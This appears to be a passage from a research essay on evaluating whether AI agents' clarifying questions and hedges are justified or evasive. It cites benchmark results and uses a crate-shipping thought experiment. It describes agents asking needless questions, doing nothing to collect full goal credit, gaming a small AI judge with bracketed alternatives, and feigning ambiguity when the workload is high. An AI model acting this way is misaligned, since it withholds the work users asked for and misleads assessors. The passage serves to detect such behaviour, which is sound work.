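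More often, they guessed without saying so. They stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempts to answer the incomplete questions. Words such as "might" and "I think" also predicted mistakes poorly. Answers containing them were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for other answers, and three quarters of all wrong answers had no such words. A grader that gives credit for cautious wording therefore mostly rewards a writing style.

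Needless questions are more common when agents have to act. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks, of which 45 were ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most needless questions, asking instead of doing the work on 17.3 percent of the clear tasks, but it was also the least likely to act without asking on the ambiguous ones, at 20 percent. Gemini 3 Flash asked the fewest needless questions, at 2.6 percent, and acted without asking on 40 percent of the ambiguous tasks. An assessor who looked at only one of these rates would pick the wrong model for some jobs.

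Making agents more careful can also reduce the share of goals they meet. On a subset of the study's tasks, three models were told to stop and ask before taking certain risky actions. Unauthorised actions fell by 52 to 71 percent, but the share of goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

In ordinary conversation, models asking too few clarifying questions may be a bigger problem than models asking too many. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. Most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60 to 80 percent, when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. Most of the models also wrongly called many clear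 questions ambiguous, so an assessor shouldn't accept an agent's claim that an order is unclear without checking it.

Training can create the opposite habit. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to score well with a small AI judge learned to ask unnecessary questions and to fit several possible replies into one by putting alternatives in brackets. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge.

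Some graders now penalise unnecessary questions and hedges. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), which tests agents that turn descriptions into engineering designs, gives zero to an agent that calls a clear description ambiguous. For unclear descriptions, it compares the agent's questions with a list of necessary questions and lowers the score for extra ones. *LHAW* (2026) flags agents that repeat a question, ask for something the task already states, or ask at least three questions for little improvement. *RankJudge* (2026) treats hedging as a flaw when the source material contains the answer.

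An evasive agent can still pass the matched case by recognising that C is heavier than B on both readings, shipping C, and making excuses only when an order really is indeterminate. Passing shows that the agent can tell the cases apart, but not that its hedge was justified. An honest agent can also fail. It might ask about C because the shipment is expensive and the order looks like a typing error, or because the scale seems broken. People may also disagree about which cases are clear. For 40 of the 48 supposedly clear tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a majority of the human reviewers agreed that no clarification was needed, so some of the "needless" questions may have been sensible.

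Not asking for clarification isn't a sign of evasion either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom ask when a reference is ambiguous. When they did ask, they often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing, which is sensible when a mistake is easy to undo.

### Was there a better action?

The test for harmful switching can also help detect evasion. The assessor looks for an available action that is at least as good on every candidate and better on at least one. This catches an agent that ships neither crate, or that ships both but packs them so badly that they score 0.55, if it could have packed them properly and scored 0.7.

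But an agent that alternates between A and B when it could have shipped both also fails the test, even though it isn't evading. Another may fail because it didn't know about the better action, so a failure is only a reason to look further.

The test also passes some evasion. Suppose the lander has room for one crate, and the agent moves both crates to the launch pad and leaves them there. If this is worth 0.1 on each reading, neither shipping A nor shipping B is at least as good on both readings, so the agent passes despite doing almost nothing.

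The assessor can catch this by comparing the action with a coin toss between the two commitments, which has an expected score of 0.5 on mass and 0.5 on weight. Leaving the crates on the pad scores much lower than that on either reading, while shipping both scores higher. The agent doesn't need to have tossed a coin for this comparison to apply. But the benchmark also depends on the number of candidates. With ten candidates that each favour a different crate, a random choice has an expected score of only 0.1 on each, so an agent can invent new meanings until the benchmark is as low as its own score.

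### Did the agent do what every candidate requires?

Most orders are clear in some respects. If the firm asks for the heavier crate to leave by Friday, fully insured, the deadline and the insurance apply whether "heavier" means more mass or more weight. The ambiguity of "heavier" doesn't excuse an agent that neglects the insurance.

Chen and colleagues give a formal version of this idea in EgoUseBench, the test in which agents watch video from a wearable camera. For each plausible interpretation, they list the acceptable outcomes, then look for any outcome that appears on every list. They call such an outcome a shortcut if the agent could identify it without the information the task is meant to test, and they revise or replace tasks that have one. When an order is indeterminate, though, the agent should aim for an outcome that appears on every list.

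No single crate is acceptable on both mass and weight, so if the lander can carry only one, the shared part of the order is just preparation. An agent could insure both crates, fill in the customs forms and then wait forever, without doing the most important thing the candidates have in common, which is to ship a crate. The assessor should therefore include "some crate leaves by Friday" in the shared part, even though the acceptable crate differs between the candidates.

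Graders can make this mistake too. The ambiguous tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* have no goal to check, so the main score counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. An agent that does nothing and says nothing gets full credit for the goal and has no unauthorised actions. The study checks for this separately, and in 22 of the 495 runs on ambiguous tasks, the agent changed nothing and didn't ask a question that distinguished at least two of the possible targets.

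Preparatory steps can also favour one candidate referent. Both readings of the order require the agent to reserve the lander, but the reservation needs a destination, which depends on the reading. An agent that asks before reserving is therefore not neglecting the part of the order that both readings share.

### Can somebody use the reply?

A statement can rule something out and still be as evasive as a useless one that rules out nothing. "The heavier crate isn't the empty one in the corner" is true on both readings and excludes a crate, but the firm still can't tell whether to expect A or B.

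A better test is whether the reply lets someone choose a crate once they have decided whether they want more mass or more weight. "One of the two is heavier" and "A has more mass and B has more weight" are both supertrue, but only the second reply passes this test.

An agent can game this test by sending 40 pages of measurements for every crate in the warehouse, since both readers could eventually find what they need. That is one reason to prefer the replies Ellinger and Groh call direct, which give the reader less to work through. An honest agent can also fail the test. If the firm asks what its old order meant, "nothing settles that" is the right answer, though it doesn't help anyone choose a crate.

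The assessor can then check whether the agent named the real candidates and no others, as the overlap score does. This check exposes an agent that asks about mass, weight, volume, price and colour to delay the work. An agent would also find it harder to lower the coin-toss benchmark by inventing candidates, provided the assessor has a list of the real ones.

Whether an agent names the candidate referents correctly doesn't settle whether its hedge is justified. An agent can name mass and weight correctly and then do nothing. Shipping both crates without comment is a good hedge, even though it names no candidates. A question can also identify the candidates accurately and still waste time, such as asking which of two bananas to peel when they look alike. When Yan and colleagues prepared their ambiguous tasks, they told the AI model that checked them to reject an instruction to peel "the banana"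 if the picture showed two such bananas, because a person would just peel either one.

### Does the excuse follow the workload?

A careful evader could pass every test so far by doing what an honest agent would do. It would ship C when the choice is between B and C, complete the paperwork, explain that A has more mass and B more weight, and ask the firm to choose. To tell the two agents apart, the assessor needs evidence about why the agent asked.

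One way to tell a justified hedge from evasion is to vary how much work the order makes for the agent while keeping everything the same for the firm. Suppose the agent has to fill in two forms for some shipments and 200 for others, and the firm pays the same price and waits just as long for both. The meaning of "heavier" doesn't depend on the number of forms, so an honest agent should ask for clarification about as often in both cases. If it finds the word unclear only when there are 200 forms, the indeterminacy is probably an excuse.

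The comparison has to hold the firm's interests fixed, because an agent has good reason to ask more often when a mistake would do the firm more harm. It also needs many orders, since a single question can't show whether the agent is evading work. It can't detect an agent that evades easy and difficult work equally, although such an agent is more likely to be detected when the choice is between B and C.
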